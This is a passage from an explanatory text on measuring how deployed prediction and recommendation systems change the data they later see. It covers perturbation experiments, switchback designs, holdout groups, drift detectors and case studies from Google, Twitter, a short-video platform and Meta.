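If the bank keeps its cutoff secret, applicants can't aim for it, so suppose they all buy 50 points to be safe. Scores then run from 350 to 950, as they did when the credit bureau added 50 points for everyone. No test of the distribution's shape can show whether applicants bought the points or the bureau added them. The bank would need other evidence, such as a rise in the account transfers that people use to buy points.

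The same happens with a published rule if the reward rises smoothly. If each extra point lowers the interest rate slightly, people at every score have a similar reason to raise their scores, and the whole distribution shifts. If a bank uses a score both to set interest rates and to reject applicants below a cutoff, applicants could pile up just above the cutoff while the whole distribution shifts. A density test would then detect only part of the adaptation.

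Secrecy may also be temporary. Hardt et al.'s *Strategic Classification* notes that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Suppose 2% of the people within reach learn the bank's cutoff each month and buy points. In the first month, the band above the cutoff holds about 220 people and the band below holds 196, a difference that could easily be chance. By the fifth month, the counts are about 300 and 180. A smooth distribution soon after launch is therefore weak evidence that people won't adapt. If the bank changes its rule every few months, applicants may never learn it well enough to form a clear pile-up, even if many are trying.

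Kehrenberg and colleagues emphasise that people can also change without trying to influence a decision. Such changes may not produce any of these signs, so a recommender may have changed its viewers' habits even if every check for strategic adaptation is negative.

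## Perturbing the system's outputs to reveal feedback

Slow changes in habits don't produce a pile-up at a cutoff, and engineers can't tell from ordinary logs whether a recommender caused them. To get evidence, engineers can make a *perturbation*, which is a small, deliberate and usually random change to the system's outputs, and observe what follows.

In the cooking equation, the recommender followed the rule u = k·x exactly, so the log couldn't separate a from b. Suppose engineers now toss a coin for each viewer each week. On heads they add three cooking videos to the home page, and on tails they remove three. If ν is the number added or removed, then

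x(t+1) = (a + bk)·x(t) + b·ν(t) + noise.

The coin toss is unrelated to television contests, the season or anyone's tastes. So if viewers who got heads watch more cooking the next week than viewers who got tails, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the extra videos caused it. The two worlds had identical logs before the coin tosses, but one extra video raises next week's viewing by 0.4 minutes in the world where the recommender sustains the interest and by 0 minutes in the world without influence.

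Knowing b also gives a. The log already showed that a + bk is 0.9 and that k is 0.5, so if b is 0.4, a must be 0.7.

### How many observations it takes

Wager, who worked on this problem with colleagues at Google, helped to derive how precise such an estimate is. According to Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, its standard error is

(standard deviation of the outcome noise) / (standard deviation of the perturbation × √n),

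where n is the number of observations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors in size. With outcome noise of 1, perturbations of 0.1 and an effect of 0.4, this gives

n = (2.8 × 1 / (0.1 × 0.4))² = 70² = 4,900.

The number of observations required depends only on the ratio of the noise to the perturbation. Chance variation of 30 minutes a week and perturbations of three videos would therefore also require 4,900 observations, each covering one viewer for one week. Doubling the perturbation cuts the number to a quarter.

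| Standard deviation of the perturbation (outcome noise = 1) | Observations to detect 0.4 | Observations to detect 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,900 | 78,400 |
| 0.2 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 3,136 |

The analyst should first subtract the predicted next score, based on each viewer's current score, from the observed next score. Otherwise the large, stable differences between viewers count as noise. In the cooking equation, once scores have settled into a steady spread, skipping this step would raise the number of observations needed from 4,900 to about 25,800.

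Attributing drift takes far more data than detecting feedback. In the earlier example, the sum a + bk rose from 0.9 to 0.95, and a rise in either a or b could explain it. To find out which one rose, engineers have to distinguish b = 0.4 from b = 0.5 using two estimates that each contain error. With perturbations of 0.1, that takes about 157,000 observations in each quarter, or roughly 12,000 viewers for 13 weeks. A large video service has that many viewers, but a hospital may not have enough patients.

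### Noise in live predictions

Wager and colleagues designed their method for companies where many models use one another's outputs, so nobody can list every way a prediction might affect later data. In their example, a search engine's model predicts whether a page is news and has learned that news pages get many clicks. If the search engine promotes pages with high scores, those pages get more clicks, which raises their scores further.

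They define feedback as the difference between the model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never released any predictions. Engineers can measure it in three steps:

1. They compute each prediction, add a random amount, record that amount, and release only the altered prediction.
2. In the next period, they fit a curve that predicts the new predictions from the old, unaltered ones. The curve captures trends and the tendency of extreme scores to return towards the average.
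3. They check whether the differences from this curve depend on the noise they added. In the simplest case the answer is a single slope, but they can also fit a curve with a jump, for instance at a threshold where another system starts to act on the score.

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes how such feedback could arise unintentionally. One team builds a model that predicts whether a search has commercial intent, using the expected cost of an ad click as an input. A second team hears about the model and starts fetching more ads for searches with high scores. More ads compete for those searches, the cost of a click rises, and the model scores those searches even higher. To detect this, the first team secretly adds noise to the scores it shares and never releases the originals. If the second team used the originals, the resulting feedback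 would be unrelated to the noise, and the test would miss it.

The published evidence for the method comes from simulations. In a pilot study, Wager and colleagues took historical logs from a search engine's model and added artificial feedback using about half a dozen rules. The rules violated the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction, but the method still recovered the general shape of the feedback. This is good evidence that the statistical method works, but it gives little evidence of how large feedback is among real users, because the researchers added the feedback themselves.

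The method also can't detect feedback that raises every prediction equally, because the noise reveals only how the response differs between higher and lower predictions. If having a recommender made everyone watch 20 more minutes of cooking, whatever it recommended, the coin tosses would not reveal the increase.

### Random exploration with recorded probabilities

A system can also choose between whole outputs at random, which engineers call *exploration*. It must record the probability of each choice because the probabilities usually differ from person to person.

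Suppose a service has 1,000 cooking fans and 1,000 other viewers. It puts a cooking video at the top of the page for 90% of the fans and 10% of the others. The next week, each fan watches 60 minutes of cooking and each of the others watches 20, whether or not they were shown the video. The viewers who were shown the video average 56 minutes and the rest average 24, so the video seems to add 32 minutes when it adds none.

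The analyst can correct this with the recorded probabilities by counting each outcome 1/p times, where p is the probability of the output the viewer received. The 900 fans who saw the video then stand for 900/0.9 = 1,000 fans, and the 100 others who saw it stand for 100/0.1 = 1,000 others. Their weighted average is 40 minutes. The weighted average for viewers who didn't see it is also 40, so the estimated effect is zero, which matches the true effect.

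If the service had never shown the video to the others, the log would lack overlap. Weighting couldn't correct that, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes in an exercise that a larger sample couldn't either. Very small probabilities cause a milder problem. At 1%, each viewer stands for 100 people, so a few unusual viewers can dominate the result.

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that random actions can also reveal short-term feedback in time series, where each outcome may depend on earlier ones. When the actions vary enough, ordinary regression recovers their effect, and his bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The proof assumes the response is linear. If it isn't, some error can remain however much data the analyst collects.

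Some systems already choose partly at random for other reasons, so their old logs may contain usable variation.

### Switching the whole system back and forth

Randomizing each person separately works badly when people affect one another. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a new pricing algorithm on some of a city's drivers. Those drivers change where and when they work, which affects the drivers still on the old algorithm. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't show what would happen if the whole city switched to the new one.

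In a *switchback* experiment, the company treats the city as a single unit and tosses a coin at set times to decide which algorithm everyone gets until the next toss. Researchers used a similar design in the 1930s and 1940s to study how diet affects milk yield, switching each cow between diets.

The difficulty is *carry-over*, the effect of an earlier setting on later outcomes. Tossing the coin too often leaves few stretches long enough for the previous setting's effect to wear off, while tossing it too rarely leaves few independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues work out the schedule that performs best in the worst case. It uses a fair coin, tossed at intervals equal to the duration of the carry-over, except that the first and last blocks are twice as long. If the effects of surge pricing on a city last two hours, the company should toss the coin every two hours, whether it records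 outcomes hourly or half-hourly.

Ignoring carry-over can bias the answer in a predictable direction. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) compare a simple rule that sends the nearest driver with a more careful rule that keeps drivers well placed for later requests. Just after each switch, the simple rule benefits from the good positions left by the careful rule, while the careful rule has to start with badly placed drivers. A comparison that ignores carry-over therefore understates the benefit of the careful rule.

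The usual remedy is a *burn-in period*, discarding the data just after each switch. In Hu and Wager's model, the error of a plain comparison shrinks only with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long. Burn-in periods can bring that factor close to four, but only if the discarded hours resemble the rest. If a company always switched at 5 p.m. and discarded the next hour, it would learn nothing about that part of the rush hour. An experiment's result also applies only to conditions like those during the experiment, so a test in December may not predict the effect in July.

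Switchback experiments are poorly suited to measuring the effects of habits. Hu and Wager's model assumes that the influence of past settings fades quickly and excludes effects that accumulate or persist. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carryover effects, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems as reasons not to use the design.

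Suppose the video service tosses a coin at the start of each block of weeks to decide whether everyone gets ten extra cooking videos a week or none. With a = 0.7, about 6% of the previous setting's effect remains after eight weeks. If the service discards those eight weeks and measures the ninth, it can fit five blocks into a year. Five coin tosses have only 32 possible sequences, so even the most striking result would have at least a 1-in-32 chance of arising by luck, however many viewers the service has. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) likewise warns that these experiments can produce many observations from relatively few independent assignments.

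### CheckerBoard detection

The methods so far measure how strongly outcomes respond. CheckerBoard detection, the work of Gower-Winter and colleagues, asks only whether a stream of cases contains model-induced drift. It replaces the model's decisions with labels that alternate by region and over time:

1. The detector divides the range of one feature into regions. It might label every case below zero "reject" and every case above zero "approve". After 1,000 cases, it swaps the labels, and it keeps swapping them.
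2. In each block of 1,000 cases, it compares the first 100 with the last 100. For each label, it calculates how the density of correctly labelled cases has changed, and does the same for incorrectly labelled ones.
3. A statistical test checks whether these two sets of changes differ.

In the main simulations, a correct label made similar cases more common. This growth changes with the labels each time they swap, whereas an outside trend would not be expected to.

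Gower-Winter and colleagues ran each setting 50 times, with 100,000 cases per run. The detector found strong feedback reliably, and it found weak feedback more often when longer blocks gave the feedback time to build up. It also worked under most outside drift, but it failed when sudden outside changes came more often than the label swaps. It could also give wrong results when a cluster of cases gradually moved from one region to another.

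The researchers set the test at the 1% level, but on data with no feedback it raised a false alarm in 0 to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. They call this rate low, but 20% is ten false alarms in 50 runs. A likely reason is that the correct and incorrect shares in each window add up to one, so any change in one share would come with an equal and opposite change in the other. The test assumes that the two sets of changes are independent. This violation alone would raise the false-alarm rate for each label from 1% to about 7%. An operator should repeat the test before acting on a single alarm.

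The researchers had no real datasets with known feedback, so they added feedback to three existing ones. Detection was nearly perfect on the water-quality and loan data, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed completely on the credit-card data, in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. At that rate, about 84% of 100-case windows would contain no fraud, so the detector would have almost nothing to compare.

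The same simulations tested two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which looked for changes in the features, detected the drift at all but the weakest level of feedback when a simple threshold classifier made the decisions. It did better than CheckerBoard in that setting, but it can't distinguish drift caused by feedback from a change in the outside world. DDM, which triggers when a model's errors increase, missed the drift in every setting. The feedback could make the classifier more accurate, so errors did not rise.

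CheckerBoard's biggest practical weakness is how many decisions it needs. When the researchers gave a quarter of the cases to the threshold classifier, the detection rate fell from 100% to 58%. When they gave it half, the rate fell to 4%. The classifier quickly pushed the data towards a stable state, leaving no further drift to detect.

### Choosing the size, duration and unit

Larger perturbations give more precise estimates but worse outputs. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions in which engineers used the added noise to estimate the feedback and then subtract it. With noise of 0.1, the early predictions were about as wrong as uncorrected ones, though they soon improved. With noise of 1.3, the predictions started badly and never became stable enough to make up for it. Noise of 0.7 worked best of the three, but the best value would differ in another system.

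Small perturbations also don't test the response to large changes, so the analyst still has to assume how the two are related. Some perturbations may have no effect. When a recommender ranks videos by score, adding 0.1 to a video's score doesn't change the order if the video ranked just above it is 0.5 ahead. The experiment then provides evidence only about videos that were nearly tied.

For habits, the analyst has to track the effect of each perturbation beyond the first week. In the cooking equation with a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, one extra video adds 0.4 minutes of viewing in the first week, 0.36 in the second and 0.324 in the third. The effect fades slowly because the recommender responds to the extra viewing with more cooking videos. If the service gave the same viewer ten extra videos every week, the effect would level off at 40 minutes. The earlier figure of 13.3 minutes left out the recommender's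 response. Engineers should therefore decide in advance whether to measure the response of people alone or of the whole loop.

The best unit to randomise depends on how people influence one another. If viewers who got heads send cooking videos to friends who got tails, the difference between the two groups understates the effect. Randomising whole groups of friends reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes designs that can detect these spillovers by randomising over several dimensions at once, such as items, users and time.

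An operator can also vary how much it experiments over time. A design by Bracale and colleagues alternates between trying models to learn the distribution map and using what it has learned, in episodes that double in length. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) evaluates such learning by its *performative regret*, the extra error of the deployed models compared with the model that would perform best once deployed. If that error measures only predictive accuracy, it leaves out the harm a bad decision does to the person who receives it.

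### Giving some people worse decisions

Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that their method deliberately misclassifies some cases, and that another method would be needed where this is unethical. Since every region gets each of two labels half the time, about 50,000 of 100,000 decisions would be wrong. A bank would probably not accept this for loans, nor a hospital for diagnoses.

Restricting perturbations to near-ties avoids most of the harm in a recommender, because a viewer who would enjoy two videos almost equally loses very little when they are swapped. The restriction protects loan applicants less. A bank may hardly care whether it lends to someone who scores 599 or someone who scores 601, because they are about equally likely to repay, but the person it refuses may care a great deal. If the score can't really separate these applicants, a coin toss seems no less fair than the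 cutoff, but being refused still does the applicant just as much harm.

The bank could instead randomize only among applicants just below the cutoff, approving half of them at random. Everyone the ordinary rule would accept still gets a loan, and the bank still learns what happens when similar people get different decisions. But some of the extra borrowers may default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

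An operator can limit the harm to any one person by capping the size of each perturbation and how often it perturbs that person's results. When the harm depends on the largest perturbation, Wager and colleagues suggest adding or subtracting a fixed amount at random. But halving the perturbation means involving four times as many people to measure the feedback with the same precision. If the harm to each person is proportional to the size of the perturbation, the total harm doubles. If it grows with the square of the size, as it roughly does for small departures from the best output, the total stays the same but is spread over more people.

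Asking users for consent addresses the objection more directly, if they understand what they are agreeing to. But it makes the evidence less representative, because volunteers may differ from other users and may behave differently while they remember that they are in an experiment.

The safest policy is to exclude high-stakes decisions from perturbation, but results from low-stakes decisions may not apply to them. If a hospital never randomises its forecasts of death, no patient is given a deliberately wrong one, but the hospital loses the most direct way to find out whether the forecasts are contributing to deaths.

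## Comparing live users with a holdout group

Perturbations work best for effects that appear within days or weeks. To measure a recommender's effect on its viewers over a year, the operator needs similar viewers who spent that year without it. A *holdout group* is a set of randomly chosen users whom the operator keeps on a fixed copy of the system while everyone else gets the updates. This randomised comparison can run for months or years.

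Large platforms already keep such groups. According to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Facebook runs thousands of randomised tests a day and excludes a holdout group from all of them to measure their combined longer-term effect.

### Four groups measured in the same week

A plain holdout gives one figure for everything the updates did. To divide that figure, the video service can take a random part of each group and swap its model for a few days:

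| Viewers' model since the reference date | Frozen model this week | Live model this week |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen (holdout viewers) | 24% | 26% |
| Live (everyone else) | 27% | 30% |

Cooking took 20% of watch time on the reference date. The holdout viewers who stayed on the frozen model now spend 24% of their watch time on it, so 4 points of the 10-point rise among live users are environmental drift. The model updates account for the other 6 points, which the service can divide in two ways.

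Subtracting along the route from 24 to 27 to 30 attributes 27 − 24 = 3 points to lasting user change and 30 − 27 = 3 to the model. Going through 26 instead attributes 26 − 24 = 2 points to the model and 30 − 26 = 4 to user change. The two answers differ by one point because viewers with a cooking habit respond more strongly to the live model than viewers without one, an interaction like the one in crossed replay.

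The first order shows what would happen after a rollback. The cooking share would drop immediately from 30% to 27%, and the other 3 points of the increase would remain until the habit faded. The second order shows that the live model initially adds 2 points for people who have never used it, and that 4 points of today's cooking share under the live model depend on viewers' past use of it. Averaging the two orders gives 2.5 points for the model's immediate effect and 3.5 for habit, but these averages wouldn't correctly predict the result of a rollback or the live model's effect on new users.

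The swap has to be short because viewers start adapting to their new model immediately. After a few months, the 27% would drift down towards 24% and the 26% up towards 30%. But if the swap lasts only a day, some of the response may just be surprise at an unfamiliar home page.

It also takes a lot of viewers. If individual cooking shares have a standard deviation of 30 points, 10,000 viewers per group give a standard error of about 0.4 points for the difference between two groups and 0.6 for the interaction. The service could easily detect the 6-point total but not be confident that the interaction exists. With 100,000 per group, the standard errors fall to about 0.13 and 0.19.

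Calling the 4 points environmental assumes that the frozen model, which still makes recommendations, was no longer building users' habits on the reference date. If it was, some of the holdout's rise is model-induced. A holdout with no recommender would avoid this problem, but comparing live users with it would measure the effect of having any recommender rather than the effect of the updates.

### Changed habits or changed histories

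Some of the 3 points of lasting user change may not be a change in taste. Recommenders choose videos based on each viewer's history, and a live viewer who moves to the frozen model has a year of heavy cooking viewing in theirs. The frozen model will therefore show this viewer more cooking videos than it shows a holdout viewer, even if the two have the same tastes.

To separate the effect of changed habits from that of stored history, engineers can add a fifth group of live viewers who get the frozen model with their history as of the reference date. If this group is at 25%, 1 of the 3 points comes from changed habits and the other 2 come from the stored history. The distinction matters for repairs because engineers can reset only the stored history, which takes an afternoon.

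Old histories become less relevant with time, so engineers could instead pair each live viewer with a holdout viewer who had a similar history on the reference date. They would then personalise the live viewer's recommendations using the holdout viewer's recent history, though the match will never be perfect. Both methods also base people's recommendations on the wrong history, which is another reason to keep the test short.

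### Learned ad blindness at Google

Google has used randomised groups to measure whether its search ads make the people who see them less inclined to click on ads (*ads blindness*) or more inclined (*ads sightedness*). *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes studies that typically ran for about three months on fixed groups of browser cookies, which stand in for users.

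Learned effects were hard to measure because they are often much smaller than direct ones. Showing more ads changes the number of clicks immediately, and if the season or another update shifts that direct effect even slightly, the shift can hide a gradual change in users. They found it practically impossible to remove such shifts by statistical modelling, so they redesigned the experiment.

One design adds a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same system after three months on different ones. Any difference that remains comes from the systems they used before. For the video service, if everyone were put on the frozen model, the comparison would be between 27% and 24%, a difference of 3 percentage points.

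The post-period design gives no result until the treatment ends. In the other design, engineers pick a new random set of cookies from the control pool each day and give them the new system for that day only. They compare these cookies with those that have had the new system throughout. For the video service, the comparison would be between 26% and 30%, a difference of 4 points. Google's two designs therefore correspond to the two orders of subtraction, so when there is an interaction they can disagree even if neither is faulty.

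Hohnhold and colleagues show the daily comparison for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each time, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and a single learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well. An analyst can use such a curve to predict later results. For example, if the learned difference is 2 points after one month and 3 after two, the gain halves each month, and the difference should level off at 4 points.

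*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main cause of blindness and sightedness was the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on. Google gave ad quality more weight in its auction and, over two years, cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. This evidence comes from Google itself, but the company took some commercial risk by acting on the results, since short tests can suggest that more ads always bring in more money.

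*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) recommends tracking how the gap between the groups changes during an ordinary experiment, which takes fewer resources. With this method, a seasonal change in the direct effect can look like a change in users. The paper describes serious errors of this kind as rare, but the Google team found that such shifts could overwhelm what they wanted to measure. Both could be right, because the risk is greater when the learned effect is small compared with the direct one.

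Suppose the gap between live and holdout viewers was 2 points in the first week and is 6 now. The 4-point increase measures how much users have changed only if the live model's immediate effect is still 2 points. The four groups make it possible to check this, and in this example, holdout viewers who switch to the live model today do go up by 2 points.

### Twitter's holdback

When Twitter introduced a personalised home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), Ferenc Huszár and colleagues compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random sample of users who had the personalised timeline. They measured how much further politicians' tweets reached with personalisation than without it. In Britain, personalisation amplified tweets from Conservative politicians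 by 176% and those from Labour politicians by 112%. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied.

This comparison corresponds to comparing the 24% and 30% groups on the video service, without the two swapped groups. By 2020, users with the personalised timeline had had years to follow different accounts and click on different things because of it. The amplification figures therefore combine what the ranking did that day with any lasting changes it had already made in its users.

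Twitter had randomised its users' past feeds, but the later experiment on X randomised only their present feeds. Randomising both for the same users would have produced all four groups.

### A sleep reminder that kept people watching

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a week-long campaign against late-night viewing that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

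Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group, and total use was 2.18% higher. In the eighth week after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

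Their explanation is that the recommender had rarely offered celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data on their interest. When those people responded to the reminders, their responses provided that data, and the recommender changed their feeds.

The feeds changed over the next eight weeks. Gaming videos' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger in relative terms, and anime's was 2.5% larger. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Time spent on live streams, which this recommender doesn't rank, didn't change.

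Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the lasting rise. It gives weaker evidence about how, because viewers' tastes and the recommender's information about them could have changed together. Viewers also played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category, but they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that viewers had become more attached to the platform. Withholding one group's campaign-week clicks from the recommender would have tested their explanation directly.

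At most one in about 400 of a user's daily recommendations changed, yet the effects lasted for weeks. Perturbing a recommender to measure feedback may therefore cause drift itself, unless engineers keep users' responses to the perturbations out of the training data.

### Live users' data in the holdout's model

Holdouts can fail even with perfect random assignment. A frozen model has fixed weights, but it usually needs fresh information about each video, such as its view count. If that count includes views from live users, a cooking video that the live model made popular will rank higher for holdout users too.

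Suppose the holdout would be at 22% if nobody had received the live model, but the shared counts raise it to 24%. The service will report 4 points of environmental drift when the true figure is 2, and it will attribute 6 points to the updates when they caused 8.

Luo and colleagues describe the same problem in their experiment. The platform trains its recommender on pooled data, so boosted users' responses could have altered everyone else's feeds and narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds, but they expect the bias to be limited, partly because only 10% of users received the boost. The proportions are much less favourable with a typical holdout. If it contains 1% of users, the other 99% supply nearly all of the shared data.

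The service can fix this by using only holdout viewers' data to compute the counts and train any updated parts of the holdout's system. But a system with 1% of the data will probably make worse recommendations, especially of new or unusual videos, and the service could mistake this difference for an effect of the live model. To check, it can give another random 1% of users a version of the live system trained only on that group's data, though it then has to run three separate data pipelines.

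### Creators who follow the majority

Separate training data doesn't help if the videos change. When the live model promotes cooking to 99% of viewers, creators have a reason to make more cooking videos, and holdout viewers choose from the same catalogue. Their cooking share rises because of the live model, but the service counts the rise as environmental drift. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Google's studies, where randomising users can't capture how advertisers react.

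An *isolated two-sided test* assigns both creators and viewers to groups. Holdout viewers see videos only from holdout creators. A second group of equal size uses the live model, and its viewers see videos only from creators in that group. Interference can be large enough to justify isolating the groups. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work associated with LinkedIn in which the bias from interference reached 230% of the effect.

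Isolation reduces what each viewer can watch, and Shen and colleagues measured the effect of this at Snap, where they work. They used the same recommendation policy in every group, so any difference came from the isolation. They tracked how much viewers watched new videos from creators they had no connection with. When they cut the available share of creators from 70% to 10%, time spent on these videos fell by 12.3% and completed views by 19.0%. In a smaller test with 2% of creators and viewers, viewing time fell by 29.8%. The effects on the whole feed were roughly a tenth as large, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the outcome measured.

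A bigger platform doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Shen and colleagues assume that each viewer watches the best match among n available videos, and that isolation leaves a fraction p of them. If very good matches become rare exponentially fast, the expected loss of quality is about

ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577).

With p = 0.1, the loss is 31% for 1,000 videos and 16% for a million. If exceptional matches are more common than that, with a power-law tail with exponent α, the loss approaches 1 − p^(1/α), which doesn't depend on the number of videos, n. For α = 10 and p = 0.1, it is about 21%.

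The service should therefore compare the isolated holdout with the isolated live group, never with its ordinary users. Even then, a creator who can reach only 2% of viewers gains less by adapting to the recommender, so the test may understate how strongly creators would respond to a full launch.

### Friends who share videos

Sharing between friends blurs the difference between live users and the holdout group, as it does between the groups in a perturbation experiment. The remedy is again to assign whole groups of friends together, which is called *cluster randomisation*.

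The price is precision, because friends tend to have similar tastes and each additional friend provides less new information. If clusters contain m people and r is the correlation between their outcomes, the experiment needs roughly

1 + (m − 1)r

times as many people. With 50 friends per cluster and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or about 3.5 times as many. Larger clusters contain more of the sharing but make the experiment more expensive, and on a densely connected platform no division stops all of it.

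### Users who leave at different rates

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they can become different if one system drives more people away. Suppose every viewer watches 100 minutes a week. Half are cooking fans who spend 40% of that time on cooking, and the others spend 8%, so the average is 24%. The live model changes nobody's habits, but a quarter of the people who aren't fans dislike it and leave. Cooking's share among the remaining live viewers is

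(50 × 40% + 37.5 × 8%) / 87.5 ≈ 26.3%.

The service would see a rise of 2.3 points and might conclude that the live model had created a taste for cooking.

Counting everyone assigned to each group, including those who left, shows the mistake. Cooking viewing per assigned person is 24 minutes in the holdout and 23 in the live group, so the share rose only because other viewing fell further. But this method measures the combined effect of leaving and watching, and can't show what the leavers would have watched if they had stayed. The live share could be anywhere from 23%, if they would have watched no cooking, to 35.5%, if they would have watched only cooking. Because so many people left, the data can't establish even the direction of the effect on habits.

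Google's studies faced a version of this problem because people who clear their cookies disappear from the experiment. Hohnhold and colleagues were asked whether the learned effects might just be a bias in long-lived cookies. They consider this unlikely because ad quality predicted the effects, and there is no obvious reason it would predict who keeps their cookies. They also checked that larger treatments had larger effects, and ran comparisons where they expected no effect.

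### A frozen model with a new catalogue

A model frozen a year ago has not been trained on the kinds of video that have appeared since. Suppose creators have invented a new style of cooking clip, and the frozen model rarely recommends it. The holdout is at 24%, but it would be at 26% if engineers had kept the old design up to date. Ordinary maintenance would then account for 2 of the 6 points that the service attributes to its updates.

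The usual remedy is to renew the holdout, perhaps every six months, by choosing new users and freezing the current model for them. These users have already had the live system, so the new holdout starts at 30% like everyone else and can measure only later changes. The service can add up the results of successive holdouts to estimate the total effect, but this assumes that the effect of each update doesn't depend on the earlier ones. Running the old and new holdouts side by side for a month gives some evidence about that assumption, but it keeps more people on an outdated system.

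Alternatively, engineers can freeze the model's design and regularly retrain it on holdout viewers' data. The model then keeps up with the catalogue but also adapts to those viewers, which creates a feedback loop within the holdout. The service would be measuring the effect of its new designs, and the 4 points attributed to the environment would include the old design's continuing influence on viewers.

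### The dispute over Meta's election experiments

The system used for comparison can also change what users see. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, academic researchers working with Meta moved randomly chosen, consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds, while a control group kept the ordinary algorithmic feeds. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) that the chronological feeds contained more material from untrustworthy sources. They found no significant effect on polarisation or the other main political attitudes they measured.

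In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the study to limit misinformation about voter fraud. According to their *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, these changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. Readers could therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

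For example, suppose untrustworthy sources normally make up 4% of the algorithmic feed and 5% of the chronological one. If emergency measures cut the 4% to 3%, the measured difference doubles from one percentage point to two, although the chronological feed hasn't changed.

The comparison between the randomised groups is still valid despite this objection, because both groups lived through the same election. It shows how a chronological feed compared with the algorithm as it was in those months, but it is much weaker evidence about the algorithm in an ordinary year. Bagchi and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they inferred the effect of the emergency measures from a fall in misinformation over time. The measures were not randomised, and the news was changing too.

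An operator can reduce this problem by recording every change to the control system, rerunning stored inputs through the system each night, and reporting results separately for the periods before and after each change. The shorter periods make each estimate less precise. Measuring the effect of an emergency change directly would require withholding it from a random group of users, which is hard to defend when the change is meant to protect users during an election.

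## Inferring the cause when no experiment is possible

A hospital may refuse to randomise its warnings, an outside auditor can't alter a platform's rankings, and nobody can randomise recommendations that have already been made. In these cases the analyst has to work from existing records and fill the gaps with assumptions, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

### What to record

For every case, the operator should store the input, the system's output, the eventual outcome and the model version in one row. If the system chose its output at random, the row should also include the probability of that choice. An operator that kept the old model can sometimes recompute missing outputs, but only if it also kept the original inputs. For example, if a video service overwrites viewers' profiles every day, the recomputed output will be based on a later profile than the one the model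 used.

The team should also record what people did with the output, such as whether a doctor treated the patient, and the dates of launches, outages and relevant outside events.

With these rows, an analyst can fit a model that predicts the outcome from both the features and the system's prediction. This failed in the census simulation described earlier because the prediction was an exact linear function of the features. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, it can work under any of three conditions: the predictions include randomness, the predictor is more complex than the natural relation between features and outcome, or the predictions take only a few distinct values. With each condition built into the simulation, the fitted model predicted outcomes under a new predictor about as well as a model trained on that predictor's own data. Outside a simulation,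 the analyst has to argue that one of the conditions holds.

### Randomness already in the system

Some systems randomise their outputs for reasons unrelated to measurement. For example, an operator may add noise to protect privacy, or draw lots between nearly equal applicants for fairness.

Suppose a lender's model assigns a group of applicants a 12% interest rate and then adds or subtracts a random amount of up to one percentage point. The log then has overlap between 11% and 13%, so it can be used to estimate how these applicants would respond to any rate in that range, but not to a rate of 8%. Noise added for privacy often has no fixed limit, so any rate is possible in principle, but rates far from 12% would be too rare to give good estimates.

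The randomness can also come from the inputs. Two students of equal ability may get different predictions because one was ill on the day of the test. An analyst who knows how noisy the test is can use such differences to help separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of ability.

### A rule more complex than people's behaviour

The cooking log couldn't separate lasting interest from the recommender's influence because the number of extra videos was always half the viewer's score. Suppose the home page has room for only 50 extra videos, so viewers above 100 minutes all get 50. At 100 minutes, the world with no influence and the world where the recommender sustains interest still both predict 90 minutes next week. At 200 minutes, they differ:

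- no influence: 0.9 × 200 = 180;
- recommender sustains interest: 0.7 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 160.

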